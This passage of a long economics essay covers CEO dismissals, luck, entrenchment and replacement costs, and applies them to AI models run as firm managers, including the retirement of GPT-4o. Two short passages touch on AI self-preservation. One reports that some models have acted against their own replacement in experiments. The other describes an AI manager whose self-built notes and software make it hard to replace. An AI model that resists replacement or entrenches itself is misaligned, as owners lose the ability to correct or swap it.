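They also measured share returns in three ways: as raw percentages, as logarithms, which shrink the very large gains, and as ranks from worst to best. This gave nine combinations. Industry performance had a statistically significant effect in only one, which combined press reports with raw returns, the choices closest to Jenter and Kanaan's.

Even that effect disappeared when Fee and colleagues replaced the usual logit model with a simple linear one. A logit model fits an S-shaped curve so that estimated probabilities stay between 0 and 1. The effect also disappeared when they kept the logit model but removed the firm's own relative performance. Removing a variable that is unrelated to industry performance can change the industry estimate in a logit model, as it did here, but would not in a linear model.

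To test whether the method could show a false industry effect, they simulated boards that ignored industry performance and responded only to relative performance measured in logarithms. They then analysed the simulated dismissals using raw returns. In the version based on all departures, a false industry effect appeared in 26% of 1,000 trials, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The rate was higher for departures that the press called forced.

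Press reports may add a bias of their own. Journalists might be more willing to call a departure a firing when business is bad, which would link slumps to dismissals even if boards behaved the same every year. *Luck and CEO Turnover*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary that Fee and colleagues wrote for lawyers, suggests that such reports may reflect what reporters believe more than how boards decide.

Jenter and Kanaan partly answer this in their appendix. If reporters merely relabelled ordinary departures as firings in bad years, voluntary departures should fall by about as much as firings rise, but Jenter and Kanaan find no clear change in voluntary departures. They also report an industry effect when they use accounting profits instead of share prices, and when they estimate separately how strongly each firm moves with its industry. Neither check repeats the combinations that made the effect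 disappear for Fee and colleagues, who also found no convincing effect with accounting profits.

The best evidence for a small industry effect comes from the broadest definition, which counts all departures. The estimated effect is close to zero and fairly precise. It could be about a quarter as large as the effect of the firm's own performance, but is unlikely to be four-fifths as large. The sample includes many small companies and ordinary retirements, so the estimate doesn't show that boards of large companies filter out industry shocks perfectly. But it suggests that a doubling of the risk is at the upper end of what is plausible.

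The one clear exception was financial firms between 2008 and 2011, where poor industry performance was associated with more departures in most of the tests. Fee and colleagues suggest that banks may have needed a different kind of manager, or that politics played a part after the government bailouts.

### Choosing the peers

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing firms with the wrong rivals. An official industry group can put a discount grocer together with a chain of wine shops. In *Product Market Peers and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jayaraman, Milbourn and colleagues (2021) instead chose peers by product similarity. On average, boards filtered out part of the common shock. They filtered out more of it when the firm had more peers, and all of it when the firm had many. This matches the theory, in which the best *b* rises with the number of peers. The board of a firm with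 few close rivals has no good way to measure the shock, and may keep some of it in the evaluation for that reason alone.

Directors may also judge a chief executive against other companies they know. In a sample of 2,590 American firms from 1997 to 2019, Chen, Duchin and Fich (2025), in *Interlocked Benchmarking*, found that 59% of independent directors sat on the board of at least one other public company. For each director, the researchers checked whether the firm's shares had done worse than those of all the other companies that director served. A one-standard-deviation rise in the proportion of directors for whom this was true raised the yearly chance of dismissal by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 2.5%. This was 1.5 to 3 times the effect of industry performance in their data.

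American law bars people from serving as directors of competing firms, so a director's other companies are usually a poor basis for comparison. A director who sits on the boards of a food company and a software company learns little about the food company's manager from software profits. When a director left, the performance of his other companies soon stopped affecting dismissals, which suggests that he had been making the comparison himself. In the 2008 crisis, bank shares fell so far that other companies looked better to directors who also sat on a bank's board. Chen and colleagues found that companies with such directors became less likely to dismiss their chief executives than similar companies without them.

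These dismissals also look like mistakes. Among firms that were the worst performer for at least half their independent directors, those that dismissed their chief executive later did worse than similar firms that kept theirs. Their shares fell 3.4% around the announcement, compared with 1.0% at firms where less than a quarter of directors were in that position. The comparison with similar firms isn't perfect, because a board may know of trouble ahead that the matching can't capture. But it shows that relative evaluation depends on having relevant peers, and that a board can carefully compare its firm with the wrong companies.

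### When the shock changes the job

The argument so far assumes that a manager who suited the company before the shock still suits it afterwards. Andrea Eisfeldt and Camelia Kuhnen drop this assumption in *CEO Turnover in a Competitive Assignment Framework* (2010, final version 2013). In their model, firms compete for managers with different skills, and an industry shock can change which skills a firm needs. Both relative and absolute performance can then affect dismissals even when the board makes no mistake.

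An industry-wide slump can give a board reason to replace a manager even if it has learned nothing new about her and does not blame her for the slump. Suppose a supermarket chain's manager scores +4 for expansion and −1 for cutting costs, while a rival candidate scores 0 for expansion and +3 for cutting costs. In a boom, expansion counts for 80% of the job and cost-cutting for 20%, so she is worth 3 points a year and he is worth 0.6. In a slump the proportions reverse, so she is worth 0 and he is worth 2.4. If replacing her subtracts 1 point a year, the board should keep her in the boom and replace her in the slump.

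This reading also fits the finding that dismissals are concentrated among managers who trail their peers. Chains whose managers have the wrong skills for the slump will fall furthest behind, while a manager who happens to be good at both parts of the job will stay ahead and keep her position.

Researchers can study such shocks through cuts in import tariffs, which let foreign competitors sell more cheaply and so expose domestic firms to tougher competition that their managers did not cause. Dasgupta, Li and Wang (2014), in *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and CEO Turnover*, compared American industries before and after large cuts with industries that had none at the time. In the five years after a cut, a firm's yearly likelihood of changing its chief executive rose by 5 percentage points, from a base of 15%. The published version, *Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm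 Performance, and Forced CEO Turnover* (Dasgupta, Li and Wang, 2018), concentrates on dismissals, which became more common and more sensitive to performance, especially at firms whose products closely resembled those of others.

Jin Peng and her co-authors studied 910 companies in 114 manufacturing industries from 1992 to 2012 and found an effect in the same direction. A firm was 3.8% more likely to change its chief executive after an unexpected rise in competition, according to the University of Colorado Colorado Springs page *How increased competition from tariffs affects CEO turnover within domestic firms*. Exporting firms did not show the same pattern.

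Dasgupta and colleagues also report that new chief executives hired from outside after a tariff cut tended to come from firms with lower costs and more asset sales. Eisfeldt and Kuhnen's argument would predict this if tougher competition makes cost-cutting more valuable. But other results suggest a simpler explanation. In the 2014 version of Dasgupta and colleagues' paper, departures rose at firms with low productivity but not at those with high productivity, and they rose where governance was weak. Some of the chief executives who left had probably been poor managers all along, with boards that acted only once the firm's survival was in doubt. Tougher competition can also make it more expensive to keep a mediocre manager, so a board might reasonably set a higher standard without changing its opinion of her.

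Tariff cuts also tend to last, whereas most recessions end within a year or two. A board can spread the cost of a new chief executive over many years of tougher competition, but it has less reason to hire a cost-cutter for a slump that may end before he settles in. The tariff evidence therefore shows that an industry shock can be a good reason to change managers, but not that boards had a good reason in the ordinary downturns of Jenter and Kanaan's sample.

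### Replaying the shock with another model

A board never finds out how another chief executive would have handled the same recession. The owner of an AI manager can come closer. If the software has kept a log of what the manager knew and decided each day, the owner can give the same information to another model and record what it would have done. Both models face the same shock and the same luck, so both terms cancel:

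*(new model's ability + shock + luck) − (old model's ability + shock + luck) = difference in ability*

Comparing a manager with peers corrects only for the shock, while replaying the log also corrects for the manager's individual luck, provided the logged events would have happened whatever the manager decided.

Some events would have been the same whichever model placed the order. Suppose a shop's old model ordered 200 crates of milk for a week in which customers bought 180, and the new model would have ordered 185. The owner can score both orders, because the size of the order didn't affect how much milk people wanted. In another week, the shop sold all 200 crates by Friday, and the new model would have ordered 260. The log doesn't record how much more milk customers would have bought at the weekend, so nobody can tell whether 260 crates would have been too many.

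Prices are harder, because if the old model kept the price at £1.20 and the new one would have raised it to £1.40, the log contains no customers who saw the higher price. The owner can reduce this problem in advance by having the system vary some prices at random. Even then, the log becomes less useful over time. After a month of different orders and prices, the new model would have had different stock, cash and perhaps competitors, so the rest of the log wouldn't match its situation. The log also contains only what the old model looked at. If the old model never asked suppliers about delays, the log won't show what they would have said.

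An owner can fill these gaps with a simulator, but the result then depends partly on the simulator's rules, as it does with invented takeovers. A replay works best for single decisions with quick results, and becomes less reliable the more the manager could have changed later events.

As with past takeovers, a model's training data may include the outcome of the shock used to test it. Data that cover 2020 will show that the pandemic emptied shops of toilet paper and that people began to cook more at home. If a model stocks up early in a replay of that spring, it may be using this information rather than forecasting. This tends to favour the replacement, because a newer model's training data usually include more recent text. Removing names and dates helps a little, but a pandemic is easy to recognise without them. The safest test is a shock that happened after both models' training data ended,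 but there may not have been one.

An owner with several sites could also compare two models without a log, for example by running 20 randomly chosen shops on one and 20 on the other through the same recession. If each shop has the variances from the earlier example and the shops' luck is independent, one year's difference between the two groups would get a weight of 0.69 as evidence about the models, compared with at most 0.10 for one chief executive's first year. Customers respond to each model's actual decisions in this test, and neither model can have read about a recession that is still going on. But the owner has to accept a year of poor results from the worse model, and she can't split decisions that affect the whole company, such as whether to buy a competitor.

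### When every firm runs the same model

Relative performance evaluation assumes that managers differ. In Jenter and Kanaan's version of the learning model, each chief executive's ability is independent of the others', so the average ability of many peers comes out close to zero. If all the firms in an industry use the same AI model, with quality *q*, this is no longer true:

*(q + shock + own luck) − (q + shock + peers' average luck) = own luck − peers' average luck*

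A board could compare its results with those of 100 competitors using the same model for ten years and learn nothing about whether the model was any good, because the comparison cancels out the model's quality. If the board kept to the old rule and dismissed the system for trailing its peers, it would be acting only on luck or on differences in instructions and staff.

The problem is smaller if only some competitors share the model. Suppose 80% of a firm's peers use the same model and the other 20% use managers who are 5 points a year better. The firm will trail the average of its peers by only 1 point a year. If replacing the model costs 2.5 points a year, a board that relied on this comparison would keep a model it should replace.

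Updates make faults in a shared AI system harder to distinguish from industry-wide shocks. If a supplier releases a version that is worse at setting prices, results fall at all its customers at about the same time, which looks to each firm like an industry downturn. A board that had learned to discount common shocks would discount the fault too. It could detect the problem by comparing its firm's results with those of firms that use other models, or by testing the new version against a saved copy of the old one, if it has one.

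Human managers can also share faults, because they attend the same business schools and hire the same consultants. Several supermarket chains can overinvest in very large stores at the same time, for example. But two people with the same training still differ in many ways, unlike two copies of a model, which have identical weights.

Switching suppliers doesn't make a new model's errors independent of the old one's either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that chose at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models, which a company would be most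 likely to use as managers, had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

Such tests have known answers, which most business decisions don't, so the 60% figure can't be applied to pricing or takeovers. It does show that an industry could use models from several suppliers and still have much of its managers' ability in common. Comparing these firms would show which model was best, but not a weakness they all shared. To find such a weakness, an owner needs an outside standard, such as a firm run by people or a test with known answers.

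### A simulated dismissal in 2024

*AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), by Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, describes a University of Cambridge experiment that shows how one early AI manager responded to a shock. The researchers had 344 people run a simulated car company and gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from that year, the same job. A virtual board could dismiss any of them.

GPT-4o beat the human players on most measures, but the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o handled sudden market collapses, like those of the Covid-19 pandemic, poorly. The best students had kept inventories low and avoided rigid commitments, while GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit without preparing for a downturn.

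The students faced the same kinds of shock, so GPT-4o's dismissal was not just bad luck. It fits the idea that a downturn reveals a lack of preparation that years of good results can hide. But the designers of the simulation chose how often markets collapsed and what the board would tolerate, and the bolder strategy would have done better with fewer collapses. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so its dismissal is weak evidence of how a current model would do. A repeat of the experiment should use different shocks, because newer models may have been trained on the published account.

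## What replacement costs and who resists it

A board that correctly judges its chief executive to be performing poorly may still keep her, because replacing her is expensive. American boards fire chief executives so rarely that, in the learning model, replacing one would have to be enormously expensive to justify the low firing rate. Either replacement is that expensive, or directors are counting costs that the owners don't bear.

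### Working back from dismissals to their cost

In *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor (2010) estimated the replacement cost that boards act on. He used structural estimation, starting with a version of the learning model and looking for the costs that would make its boards behave like real ones.

In the supermarket example, boards' estimates of their chief executives' ability after three years of results would have a standard deviation of 1 point a year. If replacement cost 1 point a year, boards that followed the rule would dismiss about 16% of chief executives at that review. If a researcher finds that they dismiss only 2%, he can infer that they act as if replacement cost 2.05 points. If a change of manager actually lowers profits by 1 point, the other 1.05 points must be something that directors care about but owners don't pay for.

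Taylor studied departures between 1970 and 2006 and used Wall Street Journal stories to decide which were dismissals, according to The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011). Boards fired about 2% of chief executives a year. His model matched this rate only if boards treated a dismissal as costing about $1.3 billion.

Only about $300 million of this was a real cost to the company, including severance, search fees and the disruption when senior managers leave and a new team sets a new strategy. Taylor attributed the remaining $1 billion to entrenchment. Directors may dread the stress of a dismissal, or not want to lose an ally or a golfing partner. They may also care less about shareholder value than about having a chief executive they are comfortable with. The model doesn't separate these motives.

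Taylor's own abstract gives a much lower figure for the perceived cost, "at least $200 million", and also attributes most of it to entrenchment. That minimum is consistent with an estimate of $1.3 billion, but the two figures are too far apart to treat either as precise.

When Taylor removed entrenchment from the model, boards fired 13% of chief executives a year instead of 2%, and shareholder value rose by 3%. The gain is small because bad managers still do some damage before boards recognise them, and each extra dismissal adds to the real costs. Boards also already fire the worst managers, so most of the extra dismissals would remove people who are bad but not terrible.

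The 3% figure also holds only if nothing else changes. In a summary also titled *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, Taylor points out that shareholders may knowingly accept a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive. If boards fired chief executives more readily, fewer people might want the job, and those who took it might avoid worthwhile risks.

Entrenchment also varied a great deal between firms. It was close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500, perhaps because directors of well-known companies worry more about their public reputations. It was lower after 1990 than before.

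I think the $1 billion is probably too high even as an average, because Taylor fitted the model to a firing rate that leaves out many removals. In the supermarket example, if the true dismissal rate were 5% instead of 2%, in line with Jenter and Lewellen's estimates, the implied cost would fall from 2.05 points to 1.64.

### Independent boards

A common remedy for a board that protects its chief executive is to appoint more independent directors, who have no other ties to the company. Noah Lyman of Warwick Business School extended Taylor's model to test how much this helps in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives* (2025). In Lyman's version, a firm pays whenever its chief executive changes, even through retirement. The board bears a further, non-monetary burden only if it fires her, and this burden represents entrenchment.

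Lyman fitted the model to North American listed companies up to 2019 and found that the effective cost of replacement was only about 15% higher for boards with low independence than for those with high independence. Independent directors may be almost as reluctant as others to dismiss a chief executive they helped choose, because the dismissal reflects badly on them too.

But the small difference could also mean that the model counts other things as entrenchment. Lyman treats retirements as unrelated to performance and reports that past profits don't predict them. Jenter and Lewellen used share prices instead and found more "voluntary" departures at firms that did badly. If some of those departures were removals, Lyman's model counts them as retirements, so it underestimates how often boards fire chief executives and overestimates entrenchment.

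The implied cost of replacement also depends on how much chief executives differ in ability. If ability in the supermarket example had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, a dismissal rate of 2% would imply a cost of only 0.57 points, because boards would gain less from replacing a chief executive. Published estimates of this standard deviation vary widely. Lyman cites 2.42 percentage points of yearly profitability from Taylor and 7 from an earlier study by Bertrand and Schoar.

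In Lyman's model, entrenchment also raises pay, because a chief executive with little fear of dismissal needs more performance pay to act in the owners' interest. Average pay in the model would fall by 9.1% without entrenchment.

Even without entrenchment, a high real cost of replacement hurts owners by keeping managers in jobs that no longer suit them. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, models firms that outgrow their chief executive's talent, or shrink until they underuse it, but keep the executive to avoid a switching cost. He estimates this cost at 20% of the median firm's annual earnings. The total loss is 4.8% of the firm's value, four times what the switching cost alone would suggest. Most of the loss therefore comes from replacements that boards don't make, so cheaper replacement would help even owners whose boards serve them faithfully.

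### Making oneself expensive to replace

A manager can also make herself more expensive to replace. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes how managers invest the company's money in things that are worth more under them than under anyone else. On a smaller scale, a secretary becomes harder to replace by organising files so that nobody else can find anything.

In their model, an incumbent with ability *a* earns *a × B(I)* from an investment of *I*, where *B(I)* is the profit per unit of ability. The best available replacement has a lower ability, *r*, in this line of business. Once the company has spent the money and can't get it back, replacing her would cost the owners

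*(a − r) × B(I)*

This gap keeps growing as she invests more, even after the investment stops being worthwhile. Suppose that *a* is 1, *r* is 0.8, and *B(I)* is 20 times the square root of *I*, in millions of pounds. Suppose also that she can bargain for pay equal to half the gap.

| | She invests £100m | She invests £225m |
|---|---|---|
| Profit under her | £200m | £300m |
| Profit minus the investment | £100m | £75m |
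| Profit under a replacement | £160m | £240m |
| Owners' loss if they replace her | £40m | £60m |
| Her pay | £20m | £30m |
| Left for the owners | £80m | £45m |

In one example, a chief executive maximises the firm's value before her pay by investing £100 million. If she invests £225 million instead, the owners lose £35 million, but she is harder to replace and earns £10 million more. If she owned 2% of the shares, her part of that loss would be only £0.7 million.

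An investment protects a chief executive from being replaced only if a successor can't easily undo it. A specialised warehouse that would sell at a large loss protects her more than hiring a thousand people, whom a successor can fire. Informal promises also protect her, because employees who trust her personally to promote them may leave if she does. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, the chief executive, left.

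This kind of protection would count as a real cost in Taylor's estimates, because profits fall when such a manager leaves. Some of the $300 million may therefore result from earlier managers' efforts to protect themselves.

Shleifer and Vishny suggest that owners limit investment budgets even when the company has plenty of cash, so they can see how a manager performs before she invests more. Owners could also promise her generous severance pay, which makes dismissing her more expensive but gives her less reason to make herself irreplaceable. Shleifer and Vishny admit that the theory is hard to test, since a manager may build huge stores simply because she likes them rather than to make herself irreplaceable.

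### What it costs to change a model

An owner who replaces an AI model pays no severance and needs no search firm. Most of the work is finding out whether the new model can do the old one's job and adapting everything around it.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch. A shop would have to repeat its tests of stock orders, refunds and staff rotas, because a new model that is better on average may be worse at one of them.

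The instructions also need revising. A firm usually improves them by trial and error, so they contain corrections for the old model's faults. If the old model ordered too much milk for a shop, its instructions may include a warning to order cautiously. A successor that is already cautious might follow the warning and leave the shop without milk.

Other software may depend on the exact form of the old model's output. A stock system that reads quantities as crates could order far too much if the new model gives them in bottles. Staff also develop habits around a model, such as checking its rotas carefully but approving its refunds unchecked, and these habits may be wrong for its successor.

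Customers' accounts of such problems are anecdotal. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down nearly 30 older models and versions in July and October. Customers objected in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One said many of them had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" adjusting retrained versions that would disappear. Another complained that the newer version of a speech model didn't follow instructions properly, and one decided to use another supplier for speech. These complaints show what can go wrong but not how much it costs, and customers who switched without trouble had little reason to post.

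An owner can reduce the risk by running both models at once, switching one shop at a time, and going back to the old model if the new one fails. This works only while the old model is still available.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users may also resist a model's replacement. Some grew very attached to the warm, agreeable manner of GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. More than 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which draws on a Wired report.

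OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style. It said their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future model retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, though that could be about 100,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal’, sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* describes users threatening to cancel their subscriptions. More than 20,000 people signed a petition, and the campaign group #keep4o (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

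This time OpenAI did retire GPT-4o. Business customers could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up for a particular purpose. The custom GPTs then moved automatically to newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software use a model. OpenAI had scheduled the oldest API version to shut down on 23 October and planned to withdraw the two remaining dated versions of the main model on 14 January 2027. In October a supporter proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights as an archive, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the continuing campaign.

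The protests influenced GPT-4o's successors and delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months, but didn't prevent it. All the resistance came from users. GPT-4o did nothing to protect itself, unlike models that have acted against their own replacement in experiments.

GPT-4o's training may still have contributed to users' resistance. According to VentureBeat, one critic, Terre, argued that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. This resembles the personal loyalty that protects a chief executive in Shleifer and Vishny's account, except that nobody had to plan it. OpenAI also wanted to change some of what users missed. Fortune reports that they disliked GPT-5.2 partly because it had more guardrails to discourage the kind of social relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

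Staff or customers could become attached to an AI manager in a similar way, although people probably feel less for a system that orders stock than for one they confide in. An AI manager that approves every leave request might be very popular with staff but expensive for the owner.

### When the supplier decides

A firm that licenses a model may have to replace it even if it does the job well, because the supplier may retire it. Old models need support, evaluation, safety monitoring and computing capacity, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the shutdowns announced in April 2026 are meant to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. These reasons concern the supplier's whole business and don't depend on a particular shop's results.

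Customers may also get less time than they expect. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models from the API, unless safety or compliance requires less. Yet on 14 October OpenAI gave three months' notice that it will withdraw the API versions of GPT-4o in January. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by paying for dedicated capacity. Organisations that use ChatGPT can turn on some older models during a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

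OpenAI released the original GPT-5 in August 2025 and will remove it from the API on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. Chief executives who left in 2025 had served an average of 7.1 years. If a firm had to change models every 16 months, it would spend less per year of service than on changing chief executives only if each model change cost less than about a fifth as much. That is probably true for a large company, given Taylor's estimate that replacing a chief executive costs $300 million, but it might not be for a small shop that could hire a new manager through a local advertisement.

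A retirement notice makes it easier to replace a mediocre model. The firm has to pay for a change anyway, so the replacement cost is no longer a reason to keep the present model, and the owner can choose the best candidate. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can avoid forced retirement, but it has to maintain the model itself.

### The two bills compared

| Cost | Chief executive | AI model |
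|---|---|---|
| Severance | Often large | None |
| Search | Search firm and directors' time | Choosing which models to test |
| Checking the successor | Interviews and references, then years of results | Tests on the firm's own tasks before the switch |
| Change of direction | New strategy and often a new senior team | Rewritten instructions |
| Disruption | New working relationships | Changes to dependent software and staff habits |
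| Lost investment | Projects and loyalties that depend on her | Retrained versions, and notes or code that suit only the old model |
| Personal cost to those who decide | Stress, a lost ally, and the admission of a bad choice | Mainly the admission of a bad choice |
| Resistance | The chief executive and people loyal to her | Attached users, and perhaps the supplier |

Replacing an AI manager requires no severance and spares directors much of the personal difficulty of firing a chief executive. That difficulty is probably a large part of what Taylor calls entrenchment. Whoever chose the system may still defend it to avoid admitting a mistake, but is unlikely to lose a friend by replacing it.

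Choosing which AI models to test as a replacement takes about as long when twenty of a firm's processes depend on the current model as when one does. Retesting, rewriting instructions and adapting software take more work as the number of processes grows. Retesting can grow even faster than the number of processes if they affect each other, because a new model that cuts prices, for example, also has to order more stock and schedule more staff. The number of pairs that might interact in this way rises from 10 with five processes to 190 with twenty.

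Retraining adds another cost that grows with use. A customer that has OpenAI retrain a model for each of its main processes loses all those versions when OpenAI shuts down the model they are built on. From 6 January 2027, even active customers will be unable to create new versions through OpenAI's self-service system, so they would have to repeat the work elsewhere or do without it.

An AI manager that writes its own notes and software can also become hard to replace, even if it isn't trying to keep its job. Skyfall's Steve can change how its component agents work together, and an arrangement that suits one model may work badly with another. An owner could limit how much the AI may build, as Shleifer and Vishny recommend for human managers. She could also have a second model run one or two processes from the same notes every few months. If the second model can't follow the notes, she can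 have them rewritten while there are still only a few.

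## Whether the successor does better

Results tend to improve after a company dismisses a chief executive for poor performance. In many cases they would also have improved if she had stayed, because boards usually act after unusually bad results, which tend to be partly due to bad luck. To measure what a successor adds, researchers have to estimate how the company would have done without him.

### Regression to the mean

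When luck contributes to an extreme result, the next result is likely to be closer to the average, because the luck is unlikely to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

In the supermarket example, a board that saw a single result of −8 estimated the manager's ability at −0.8. This is also the best forecast of her next result, because luck averages zero, so she should improve by 7.2 points without doing anything differently. The forecast for an average successor is zero, an improvement of 8 points. A board that compares the year before the dismissal with the year after will credit the successor with all 8 points, although only 0.8 of them come from replacing her.

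| Her record | Forecast if she stays | Forecast for an average successor | Apparent gain from dismissal | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year at −8 | −0.8 | 0 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 3 years at −8 | −2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 years at −8 | −4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

If replacing the chief executive lowers results by 1 point a year, dismissal after one bad year leaves the owners slightly worse off. Results still rise by about 7 points, so the board will probably conclude that it made the right decision. The owner of an AI manager can make the same mistake. A shop that switches models after its worst month will probably have a better month next, whichever model it installs.

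Researchers usually separate the successor's effect from a recovery from bad luck by comparing companies that dismissed their manager with companies that had equally bad results and kept theirs. Both groups should recover from bad luck to the same extent, so any further improvement in the first group may be due to the successor.

But the comparison can understate the benefit of replacing a manager if boards know more than researchers do. Suppose the boards that dismiss their managers know privately that the managers' ability is −3, while the boards that keep theirs know it is −1. Successors of average ability, which is 0, will then beat the retained managers by only 1 point, although they are 3 points better than the people they replaced. The comparison can also overstate the benefit if companies that dismiss a chief executive have active owners who are fixing other problems at the same time.

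### Companies that changed their chief executive

In *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (2002), Huson, Malatesta and Parrino made this kind of comparison for 1,344 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1971 and 1994, 16% of which they classified as forced. Their main measure was return on assets, meaning operating income as a percentage of the company's assets. They matched each company with others, usually in the same industry, whose return in the year before the change was within 10% of its own. They then measured how returns changed from that year to three years after the new chief executive arrived.

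The raw change in returns reflects the change in managerial quality, the industry shock and the company's own luck. Subtracting the change at the median company in the industry removes the shock. Subtracting the change at the matched companies should also remove the recovery from bad luck, leaving the change in managerial quality.

| Average change in return, in percentage points | Raw | Relative to industry | Relative to matched companies |
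|---|---|---|---|
| After forced departures | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| After voluntary departures | −0.5 | No clear change | +0.9 |
| After all departures | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.9 |

On average, companies that dismissed their chief executive did better than similar companies that were struggling as much. Huson and colleagues take this as evidence against the scapegoat hypothesis, which holds that managers are equally able and that boards dismiss the unlucky ones to keep the others working hard. If that were true, companies with a new manager should recover no faster than the companies they were compared with.

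The typical dismissal looks less successful than the average suggests. The median company's return rose after a dismissal, both in raw terms and relative to its industry, but the median change relative to matched companies was not distinguishable from zero. A minority of companies with large gains may therefore account for the average. Huson and colleagues also found no reliable difference between forced and voluntary departures, although a board that removes a poor manager should have more to gain than one whose chief executive retires.

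The matching has a weakness too. Returns at companies that changed their chief executive had been falling for two years, whereas a matched company might have earned the same low return for a decade. A company whose returns have just fallen has more room to recover, whoever runs it. Huson and colleagues got similar results when they matched on average returns over three years, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. They could also measure the later change at only 1,002 companies, partly because some had not survived.

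Other research gives little reason to expect a large average gain. *Dust in the Wind* (Van Ours, 2026) cites a review by Hilger and colleagues of 91 studies published between 1960 and 2010, some on why companies dismiss executives and some on what happens afterwards. The reviewers concluded that the effect of changing managers was not statistically different from zero. An average near zero could mean that successors make little difference, or that good and bad appointments cancel out.

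### Unlucky teams and bad teams

In football, researchers can partly separate bad luck from bad management. *The Performance Effects of Wise and Unwise Managerial Dismissals* (Flepp and Franck, 2021) does this with expected goals, a measure of the chances a team creates. Analysts use thousands of past shots to estimate how likely each new one is to go in, given the distance, angle, body part and type of pass. A team that takes five shots with a 30% chance each has 1.5 expected goals, even if it scores none. A team that keeps losing while creating better chances than its opponents has probably been unlucky.

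Flepp and Franck call a coach's dismissal "wise" if the team had played badly and "unwise" if it had played well enough but lost through bad luck. Their data cover five seasons in the top five European football leagues. Wise dismissals improved later performance compared with similar cases in which the club kept its coach. According to van Ours's description of the study, results after unwise dismissals would have recovered even if the club had kept its coach.

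Van Ours studied 31 changes of manager over seven seasons of the top Dutch league. For comparison, he used seasons in which the same clubs had fallen about as far short of bookmakers' expectations but kept their manager. Clubs earned 0.21 more points per match after a change than before it. In the comparison seasons, they earned 0.38 more after the point at which they might have made a change. When he allowed for opponents' strength, the gains were 0.27 and 0.34. Neither difference is statistically significant.

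Van Ours studied so few changes that his figures don't rule out a benefit of up to about 0.2 points per match, or three to four points over half a season. His figures are also compatible with Flepp and Franck's result, because he doesn't estimate separate effects for unlucky teams and bad ones. If clubs often dismiss managers after bad luck, the average effect could be close to zero even though some dismissals help.

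Football is better evidence about how boards misread luck than about how much a new chief executive can achieve. A coach who arrives in mid-season inherits a squad and has a few months of matches left, whereas a chief executive can replace the senior team, sell a division and wait several years for the results. Dismissed coaches often find another job within the season, but dismissed executives in 1989 research cited by van Ours had no job at another firm for at least three years. Company boards also have no equivalent of expected goals. Directors can look at lost customers or delayed projects, but they don't have thousands of similar cases from which to estimate how likely a given takeover is to succeed.

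The owner of an AI manager could build something similar for routine decisions. If a shop's log records the sales forecast at the time of each order, she can score the order against the range of likely sales instead of the sales that followed. A manager that ordered sensibly before an unexpected heatwave would then keep a good score even if the shop ran out of ice cream.

### The pool of candidates

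A board gains from dismissing a poor chief executive only if it can find someone better. Parrino (1997) found that when the companies in an industry were alike, boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive and to hire the successor from another company in that industry. A board can recognise a poor manager more easily when it can compare the company with similar rivals, and those rivals employ people who already know how to run such a business. A company with an unusual business has fewer such people to choose from.

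The value of a larger pool depends on how well the board can judge the people in it. If ability follows the normal distribution used earlier, the expected advantage of the candidate who looks best is

*r × standard deviation of ability × e*

Here *r* is the correlation between the board's assessment and true ability, which is 0 if the assessment contains no information and 1 if it is perfect. How many standard deviations above average the best candidate should be is *e*, which is 1.16 for five candidates and 1.54 for ten. Suppose interviews and references give an *r* of 0.3, and ability again has a standard deviation of 2 points a year. With five supermarket managers to choose from, the board should get one who is 0.7 points a year better than average. Doubling the number of candidates raises this to 0.9, while doubling the accuracy of the assessment raises it to 1.4.

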